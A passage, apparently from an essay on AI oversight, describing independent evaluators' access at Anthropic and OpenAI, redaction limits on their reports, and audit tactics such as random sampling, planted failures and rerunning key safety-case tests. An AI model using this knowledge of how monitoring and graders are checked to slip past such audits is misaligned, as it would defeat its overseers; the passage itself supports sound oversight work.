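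Evaluators' access has since widened. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

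The redactions can be substantial, as they were in METR's October study of AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research. Readers learned what METR concluded and that it had seen information they could not, so they had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is still an improvement, since METR did not build the models. Carlucci and colleagues similarly recommend giving the public aggregate figures and giving a designated auditor the full operational data in confidence.

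Anthropic's agents make more than a billion decisions a month, so six people can read only a small fraction of what they do. If the six use Claude to search the records, they bring back the dependence on Claude that they are there to remove. They can accomplish more by choosing their own random samples, planting failures that Anthropic's graders don't know about, and rerunning the few tests the safety case depends on most.
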